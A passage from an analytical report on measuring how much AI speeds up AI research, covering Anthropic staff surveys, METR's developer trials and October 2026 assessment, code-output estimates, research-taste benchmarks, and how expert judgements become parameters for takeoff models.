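|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | fewer than 20 | median 2, mean above 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | median about 4 |

These figures do not form a reliable trend, because the questions and the groups surveyed changed. For example, the Opus 4.5 respondents were heavy users. The choice of average also matters in such small samples, as the difference between the median and the mean for Opus 4.5 shows.

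In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic found that its staff used Claude in 60 percent of their work. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 27 percent of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of that work was surely valuable, but answers to a question about time saved would include all the time it would have taken by hand.

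The figure of 4 has attracted the most attention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a median estimate that research staff produced 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, as they would have with no AI. In the model's system card, which describes its capabilities and risks, Anthropic reports a geometric mean of about 4, with a wide spread. The company takes the result seriously and considers it consistent with its own experience, but it does not think AI progress has accelerated nearly as much. It notes that researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own and found them overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

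### What the figure of 4 might mean

Ryan Greenblatt objects in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people spent answering it. He lists four things that "productivity uplift" could mean:

- *Serial acceleration* is how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to do equally well.
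- *Parallel acceleration* is how many times larger the company would have to be.
- *Current work acceleration* is how much longer this week's tasks would have taken without AI.
- *The share of work done by AI* could be measured by lines of code, for example.

A fourfold serial acceleration would be a much bigger change than the others. If Greenblatt believed Anthropic had achieved it, he would cut his median estimate of the time until fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3 years. His own guess for the acceleration was about 1.55 times, and he thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

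METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents compared how long their current tasks take with how long those tasks would take without AI. This is Greenblatt's third meaning, which overstates value for the same reason as in the website example. If so, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the overstatement.

Anthropic's surveys can also err in the other direction. The 16 staff who assessed Opus 4.6 had to judge whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises several features of this question:

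- The lowest available answer covered every probability below 50 percent.
- The accompanying text described capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. All of this makes the model look less capable, whereas asking about time saved makes it look more useful. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people the replacement question and did not follow up with them, though it expected that this would have lowered the numbers.

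### From researcher uplift to overall speedup

Kwa (2026) guesses that the overall speedup of AI research and development reaches 2 when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5. If a 1 percent rise in uplift always raises the pace by the same percentage, that percentage, the elasticity, is ln 2/ln 3.5 ≈ 0.55, and:

speedup = uplift^0.55

Uplifts of 1.4, 2 and 4 then give speedups of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.2. Kwa cites Greenblatt's formula, where the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so Kwa and Greenblatt are not independent sources for 0.55. Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement and also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

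Even 2.2 may overstate the effect on AI progress as a whole. Greenblatt attributes about a third of that progress to larger training runs, and making researchers more productive does not make training runs grow faster. On his assumptions, the overall speedup from an uplift of 4 is ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.8.

| Researcher uplift | Research speedup, elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.55 | Elasticity 0.7 | All AI progress, elasticity 0.55 |
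|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Estimates from company budgets suggest an elasticity below 0.55. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of a third, which turns an uplift of 4 into a research speedup of about 1.6. The result depends just as much on what respondents meant by uplift, because Greenblatt's formula uses serial acceleration. If they meant that AI was as useful as having four times as many colleagues, and λ is 0.6, the serial equivalent is 2.3 and the research speedup is about 1.6, even with an elasticity of 0.55.

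Anthropic's estimate of how much uplift speeds up overall progress is much lower than any of these authors' estimates. In April 2026, it calculated that doubling the speed of overall progress would require an uplift of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt's assumptions require 5.3 times, and he understands the AI Futures Model to require about 8. He is very sceptical of the 40-times figure if it refers to serial acceleration, and asked Anthropic to publish its model or have outsiders review it.

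Anthropic's later statements also make 40 hard to believe. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than 2, while the private version had a central estimate just below 2. If the April and August figures describe the same quantity, either uplift rose about tenfold in four months or, as seems much more likely, Anthropic gave researchers' output too little weight in April.

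METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is a rough outside check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined employee surveys and data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate applies to well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which implies a speedup of about 1.8 from AI, the same as the table gives for an uplift of 4. But METR's estimates of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the models in use by then were newer than the one in the March poll.

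Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more computing power, and some of the acceleration then comes from the extra chips. If half of the doubling came from AI, the speedup would be 1.5, which corresponds to an uplift of about 2.7 on Greenblatt's assumptions. Kwa's separate analysis of how much code Anthropic's staff write points to about 2.5.

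Tadepalli's argument also affects how modellers should use the conversion, which assumes fixed computing power. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula add up to 1, so if research compute grows in proportion to uplift, doubling uplift doubles the pace of research. A simulation that already includes growth in research compute should apply the elasticity to labour alone. If the modeller instead enters a measured overall acceleration as the effect of AI, the simulation counts the extra compute twice.

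### Better questions and respondents

METR recommends that companies define value carefully and ask about it instead of speed. It would also shorten its questionnaire, because many participants complained of fatigue. For a takeoff model, the most useful question is probably Greenblatt's about serial acceleration, since the answer fits directly into his formula. Also asking about parallel acceleration would show whether respondents understand the difference.

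METR and Greenblatt would survey different people. METR suggests managers or staff who study productivity, who may judge better than individual researchers whether extra output was worth having. It also wants a large enough sample. Greenblatt prefers employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are unrepresentative. His preference seems right for estimating a model parameter, because averaging many answers does not remove a misunderstanding that most respondents share. However, people who follow AI forecasting may repeat published estimates they already know.

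Real stakes might make the answers more honest. METR proposes asking people how much money they would accept to give up their AI tools for a month, then actually taking the tools away from some of them. Employers should answer too, since they gain most from the tools. Greenblatt would prefer a third party to run the surveys in the same way at every AI company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that outside organisations design surveys of self-reported productivity. It also recommends that companies use staff surveys to compare how much safety research and capabilities research have been automated.

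Even with better measures of uplift, the elasticity would still have to be estimated by judgement. The same questionnaire could ask managers a reworded version of the question Cunningham and colleagues suggest, about how much faster a team would progress if everyone worked twice as fast with the same chips. A typical answer of 1.5 times would imply an elasticity of ln 1.5/ln 2 ≈ 0.58, and an answer of 1.2 times would imply about 0.26.

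## Experiments and workplace records that measure the speedup

Researchers can also measure the speedup from AI with randomized trials or workplace records, without asking anyone to estimate it. Studies so far have measured different quantities, from the time a coding task takes to the pace at which a company's models improve, and each quantity belongs in a different part of a takeoff model.

### Two randomized trials

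Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They forecast beforehand that AI would cut the time per task by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers' belief afterwards corresponds to an uplift factor of 1.25, compared with a measured factor of 0.84.

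Those tools are long out of date, so 0.84 is no longer a useful input. The trial is still a reason to distrust self-reported gains.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

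Some developers refused to take part. METR was paying $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2.

If developers leave even a few tasks out of a trial, it can miss most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer leaves out the long task, the trial shows no speedup at all. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

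Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Some also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. A trial without these problems would still measure only the time saved on coding. To estimate researcher uplift from that, a modeller would also need to know how much of research is coding and how valuable the extra output is.

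### Transcripts of work with AI

METR also tried a cheaper method, analyzing 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. METR compared this with the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people.

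The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others usually ran only one. METR's first trial had developers do one task at a time, so it could not have detected a gain from running several agents.

METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on uplift. The language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of those made by staff, but they were usually too high. The transcripts also include work that people would not have done without AI. In a sample from one staff member, such work made up about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI. If that work had no value, the person's true gain on those tasks would be little more than half the measured factor.

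The transcripts also leave out everything people do without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, a speedup of 2.5 times. But if the researcher also split an eight-hour day evenly between coding and meetings before AI, that day's work would now take five hours, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

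### From merged code to researcher uplift

Anthropic has published a record that covers far more people. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors to the company's codebase each merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. The ratio was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

Eight times as much code is not eight times as much research. In July 2026, Kwa used a production function to estimate what it implies for researcher uplift. Let M be the factor by which code output rose, and c the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, and AI helps only with coding, then:

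uplift = M^c = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa set c at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

The result hardly depends on the elasticity, provided that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research:

| σ between coding and other work | Researcher uplift | Implied speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
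| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would need AI to make coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, researchers code nearly all day, so a much smaller speedup explains the same output. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck. For small departures from σ = 1, the cancellation is exact when M is e², or about 7.4.

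The coding share, c, affects uplift much more than σ does. Uplift exceeds 2 only if c is above one third. Uplift is 1.9 at c = 0.3 and 4.3 at c = 0.7. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about c but keeps it at 0.5 throughout.

Kwa also considers several reasons the true uplift could be lower. AI may help less with the code that matters most, which would reduce the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's first trial wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for both effects reduces the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

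Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output rose from 2.5 to 8 times its earlier level. But some of the new code may be barely useful, and researchers may write more than they should because coding with AI is fun. One reader of Kwa's post gave the example of a product development team that can now test more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

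Kwa still concludes that uplift is probably above 2, because the estimate assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that uplift is much higher than 2, since two fairly ordinary corrections lowered the estimate to about that level.

The same data also provide evidence about σ. If code and other work had to increase in step, even instant coding could only have doubled code output, because researchers spent half their time on other work. An eightfold rise in code output rules this out if researchers allocate their time well. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times as fast and that staff now spent less than 17 percent of their time on it. This elasticity is between one person's activities,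 so it is relevant to substitution between research tasks, as in Tadepalli's model, but is not evidence of how well labour replaces computing power.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the pace of progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

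The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models affect this estimate. It was about 1.7 before Anthropic's latest internal models were available, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

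The 95 percent interval does not include variation from the choice of method, which produces the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, for which METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 may understate its progress. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

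*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private August risk report. This is similar to the main estimate and gives it some support, though both rely on data from Anthropic.

The share of the acceleration due to AI, about 80 percent, is the assessors' judgement and not a measurement. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. A takeoff model needs only AI's part, so the assumed share matters:

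| Total acceleration | Speedup from AI if its share is 50% | If its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Readers cannot check the 80 percent figure because, METR reports, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers.

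The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which modellers need to calculate r, and details of bottlenecks, which might have helped them estimate σ. Publishing it might not have settled the value of either parameter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

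The assessment therefore estimates the overall speedup, on tasks with clear answers, but not researcher uplift. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, tried to infer uplift from the overall speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra reasons that training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If research labour and experimental compute are equally important, uplift has to be the square of that, or a factor of 4 to 9.

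Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. β represents this effect in the law of motion. With β at 0.5, each extra doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 29 percent, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. It is four times Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, although Kwa's is for a few months earlier.

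METR's result does not show which is closer to the truth. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and larger training runs had previously accounted for a third of progress, then software improved about 2.1 times as fast. Leaving aside the effect of β, the elasticity of research speed to uplift would then be about 0.8 if uplift was 2.5, and about 0.3 if it was 10. A company that measured both uplift and software progress over the same months could estimate this elasticity directly.

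### Measuring research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can choose good experiments, which measures of coding speed and code output do not show. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments. Each run has 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

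Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 4.37). Multipliers for leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months (interval, 1.7 to 5 months) after that. The intervals are wide because results differed greatly between the eight problems.

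The acceleration disappears when Jaffe and Sherburn compare only the final results, ignoring how much compute each model used. By that measure, performance relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The compute multiplier is still the better input for a takeoff model, because it can multiply experimental compute in the equations. But it measures how much sooner a researcher gets a result when running one experiment at a time, and the gain could be different for AI companies, which run many at once.

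Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing models. In the AI Futures Model, with parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, research taste doubled about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *TasteVal* gives a doubling every 4.6 points. With 4.6 in place of 8, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed take less time than the last in 88 percent of simulations, up from 51 percent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

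In the model from Cunningham and colleagues, a doubling every 4.6 points raises effective experimental compute by about 15 percent per point. At that rate, if AI does all the research, algorithmic progress sustains itself over most of the range they consider plausible for the returns to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

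Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The extrapolations depend on the recent trend continuing and on it holding in much larger research projects. They also depend on the unmeasured parts of taste, most importantly deciding which problems to work on, improving as fast as the measured parts.

Evidence on that part is less favourable to AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with what researchers went on to publish. AI systems matched people on broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. Both benchmarks score agreement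 with people, so a model with better judgement than people would lose points where it disagreed with them. The results are still a good reason not to assume that all of research taste doubles every three months.

The problems in *TasteVal* also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. None of the human submissions had one either, so this result is little help in comparing AI with people.

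Another experiment, by Jaffe and Sherburn, directly tested whether AI labour can replace experimental compute, which is relevant to σ. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments without giving it more computing power to run them. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The experiment is too small and imprecise to give a value for σ.

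## Asking experts for model parameters instead of forecasts

Modellers have to rely on people's judgement for parameters that nobody has measured. They can ask people to forecast the outcome, such as the year AI will be able to do every job, or to estimate each parameter that a model uses to calculate it.

### The trouble with asking for dates

The largest collection of outcome forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the survey has run since 2016 and had 2,778 respondents in 2023. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that half of them were given fixed years and estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by each one, while the other half were given fixed probabilities and estimated the matching years.

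Both versions of the question ask for points on the same curve of probability against time, so two large groups from the same population should give roughly the same curve. Their curves were very different, and people who received fixed years generally put the milestones later. The definition of the milestone mattered even more. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Machines that could do every task better than people could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first.

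As a short summary of experts' answers, AI Impacts suggests a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This 55-year range accurately describes the answers, but it is little help in choosing parameters. Two people might both expect 2048, one because returns to research are high and the other because companies will keep buying chips.

Shorter-term forecasts have problems too. In late 2025, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best AI model to solve 33 percent of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. This is a coarse measure, since the model solved five of only 15 problems, but the experts had expected that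 score to take about five years.

None of this shows that questions about parameters work better. The answers to METR's three questions about the value of AI tools also should have differed in predictable ways but didn't.

### Conditional forecasts in the 2025 pilot

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried an approach between asking for forecasts and asking for model parameters. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) describes a pilot in which participants gave the probability of rapid acceleration, first unconditionally and then assuming AI had passed particular tests. A conditional forecast isolates one step in the process, from what AI can do to how fast it then improves.

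The participants were eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting general events. Five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, and all eight had some experience of forecasting AI. METR warns that these experts do not represent AI experts in general.

The main question was about effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, it would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

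The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. When participants assumed that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent but the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent, which removed most of the disagreement. Assuming superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, changed the answers little, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The groups diverged again when they assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The expert participants then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

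The two groups disagreed much more about how acceleration would affect the world. The pilot covered four extreme events, such as energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent, and a gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become as general as human intelligence, but the superforecasters were split on this, and a takeoff parameter cannot represent that disagreement.

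Even the more relevant answers are hard to put into a simulation, because each is a probability for a single threshold. Suppose a modeller wants a lognormal distribution for the speedup after automation, with an 18 percent chance of exceeding 3. A wide distribution with a median of 1.5 fits, and so does a narrower one with a median of 2, but the first makes a tenfold speedup more than 40 times as likely as the second. Asking about one more threshold would have settled which to use and made the answers usable. The result would still have been unreliable, with 18 people, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

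### How the AI Futures Model turned answers into parameters

The developers of the AI Futures Model needed values for a function like the one given earlier for labour and compute. In the December 2025 version, research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, X, which depends on coding labour L and experimental compute K:

X = [α·K^(ζρ) + (1−α)·L^(λρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and λ and ζ, with default values of 0.5 and 0.65, allow for diminishing returns to each input. Few people have an opinion about ρ, so the developers based these parameters on estimates of what would happen to research in particular situations, such as a project having its experimental compute cut to a tenth, or having unlimited coding labour and the same compute.

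As before, both inputs start at 1 and a negative ρ means that unlimited labour can raise throughput only to a maximum, here α^(1/ρ). The developers' 90 percent interval for this maximum ran from 2 to 201 times today's pace, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 20. Combined with their median ρ of −0.155, a maximum of 20 gives:

α = 20^(−0.155) ≈ 0.63

These values imply that cutting compute to a tenth would slow research by a factor of about 2.7. A researcher who finds that implausible can say so without knowing about production functions, and the modeller can then adjust the parameters until they fit both answers.

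The conversion also shows why asking for σ directly is risky. With equal weights on labour and compute, and ignoring the extra exponents, a maximum of 20 corresponds to σ = 0.81 and a maximum of 201 to σ = 0.88. Most people would treat those two values of σ as much the same answer, although the maximums differ by a factor of about ten.

The developers had survey answers about research taste from 12 people. The model assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor. In the model, the experiments of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, are 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5.

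The answers allowed a rough test of that assumption. The developers compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain between the median and the top. If the assumption holds, the ratio is 1. The median was 1.01 if "the top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it meant the best of 100. (The size of the group matters because the best of 1,000 people is further above the median than the best of 100.)

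This is mildly reassuring about differences between people, though the developers put little weight on such a small survey. It provides no evidence about AI far outside the human range. For a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, the formula gives experiments 45 times as valuable, but no respondent has worked with such a researcher. It is also unclear what respondents counted when they compared colleagues. A leading researcher sets directions for everyone else, and a respondent who includes that influence will give a higher figure than one who considers only the researcher's own experiments.

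The survey also left out how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, the parameter that most affects the length of the takeoff in this model. The developers estimated this rate from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. *TasteVal* has since measured part of it directly.

### Questions about consequences

The approach used for researcher uplift also works for other exponents. Suppose a research manager says that doubling the number of researchers, with compute fixed, would yield 30 percent more progress. The implied elasticity of progress to the number of researchers is log₂(1.3), or about 0.38.

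The calculation treats "30 percent more progress" as a 30 percent faster pace. Over a year the two differ, because a faster team reaches the harder problems sooner. Suppose β is 0.5, research effort is constant, and efficiency starts the year growing at a logarithmic rate of 1.1 per year, the figure Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. To make 30 percent more progress by the end of the year, the team then needs a pace about 40 percent faster at any given level of efficiency, which makes the elasticity 0.48. It would be better to ask how much sooner the larger team would reach a fixed result, since β does not affect that answer.

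Cunningham and colleagues propose a question in three parts. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with:

- twice the researchers and the same compute
- twice the compute and the same researchers
- twice as much of both

The third answer gives λ, because doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. Comparing all three answers, each expressed as a multiple of today's progress, gives σ. If the first two multiplied together equal the third, σ is 1. If their product is smaller than the third, doubling one input raises progress by a larger factor when the other doubles too, and σ is below 1.

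The method needs precise answers. In the table below, a manager always expects 30 percent more progress from doubling researchers and 40 percent more from doubling compute, and only the third answer changes.

| Extra progress from doubling both | λ | σ | Fastest pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.77 | 4.3 | no limit |
| 82% | 0.86 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 3.9 times today's |
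| 100% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 2.1 times today's |

A manager who rounds 90 percent up to "about double" nearly halves the estimated maximum, so three figures recalled from memory are too imprecise to estimate it. The question is much better for estimating λ and the relative importance of labour, which change little from row to row. In the 82 percent row, for example, researchers account for 44 percent of the response to both inputs. A modeller can compare that figure with labour's share of the company's research spending. Cunningham and colleagues expect the two to match if the company minimises its costs, so the comparison would at least show whether managers' spending is consistent with their answers.

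Asking experts about larger hypothetical changes reveals more about σ. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labour. They estimated how much faster a company would then make what would normally be three, ten and 30 years of progress. The estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast. Most researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

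If these figures are the most that extra labour could achieve, and labour and compute have equal weights, they correspond to values of σ from 0.5 to 0.81 when λ is 1, or from 0.63 to 0.88 when λ is 0.6. The conversion is rough, because staff and chips would also have grown during the ten ordinary years used for comparison. The questions that would determine σ are also the ones people have least experience to answer, because managers have seen teams grow but have never had unlimited staff.

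### Experts who reject the model

An expert may also think the parameters belong to the wrong model. One of the most important inputs in Davidson's 2023 model is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for AI that can readily do 20 percent of them. In the summary published by the funder Coefficient Giving, Davidson's best guess was about four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seemed plausible.

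Davidson sent reviewers a questionnaire. The questions, which appear in one completed form, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, covered how convincing the report was, what it had missed, how the reviewer's own view of takeoff speed differed, and how to improve the sensitivity analysis. Reviewers were not asked for a value or range for any parameter.

The reviewer used this freedom to criticize the evidence for the FLOP gap. Some of that evidence came from how much compute AI had needed to go from weak to strong human play in games such as Go. This measures a range of skill within one task, whereas the FLOP gap is between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks. The reviewer also objected that Davidson had averaged several lower bounds as if they were estimates. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, the combined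 lower bound is four, not the average of three.

These criticisms suggested a larger gap and so a slower takeoff. But the reviewer also saw a good chance that takeoff would be much faster and sooner than Davidson predicted, because new methods such as chain-of-thought reasoning might produce sudden gains that the model could not represent. A modeller who had asked only for the size of the gap would have concluded that the reviewer expected a slower takeoff. The later success of reasoning models suggests that the reviewer's objection to the model's structure was at least as useful as a better estimate of the gap.

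Greenblatt had a similar difficulty when reviewing *GATE* for Epoch AI. After about three hours with the paper, he thought it effectively ignored AI becoming faster or better than people at research. On the website, even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He suspected, but was not sure, that he could not correct this by adjusting parameters. Asking him for a distribution over each input would have produced numbers that did not represent his view.

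The AI Futures Project's own revisions suggest that a model's structure can matter more than its parameter values. Its December 2025 model predicted superhuman coding AI about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 forecast. New parameter estimates accounted for about one of the five years, and slower projected growth in compute and staff for another. The other three came mainly from changes to how the model treated research. The earlier model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns to software research, and it had not treated experimental compute as an input. Even perfect expert estimates of that model's parameters would not have corrected either omission.

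### Does splitting the judgement help?

The clearest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, held in 2022. Its participants made forecasts that could serve as inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates when AI will become transformative. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the model's results with what participants said when asked directly:

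| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model run with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer | 3.75% | 16% |

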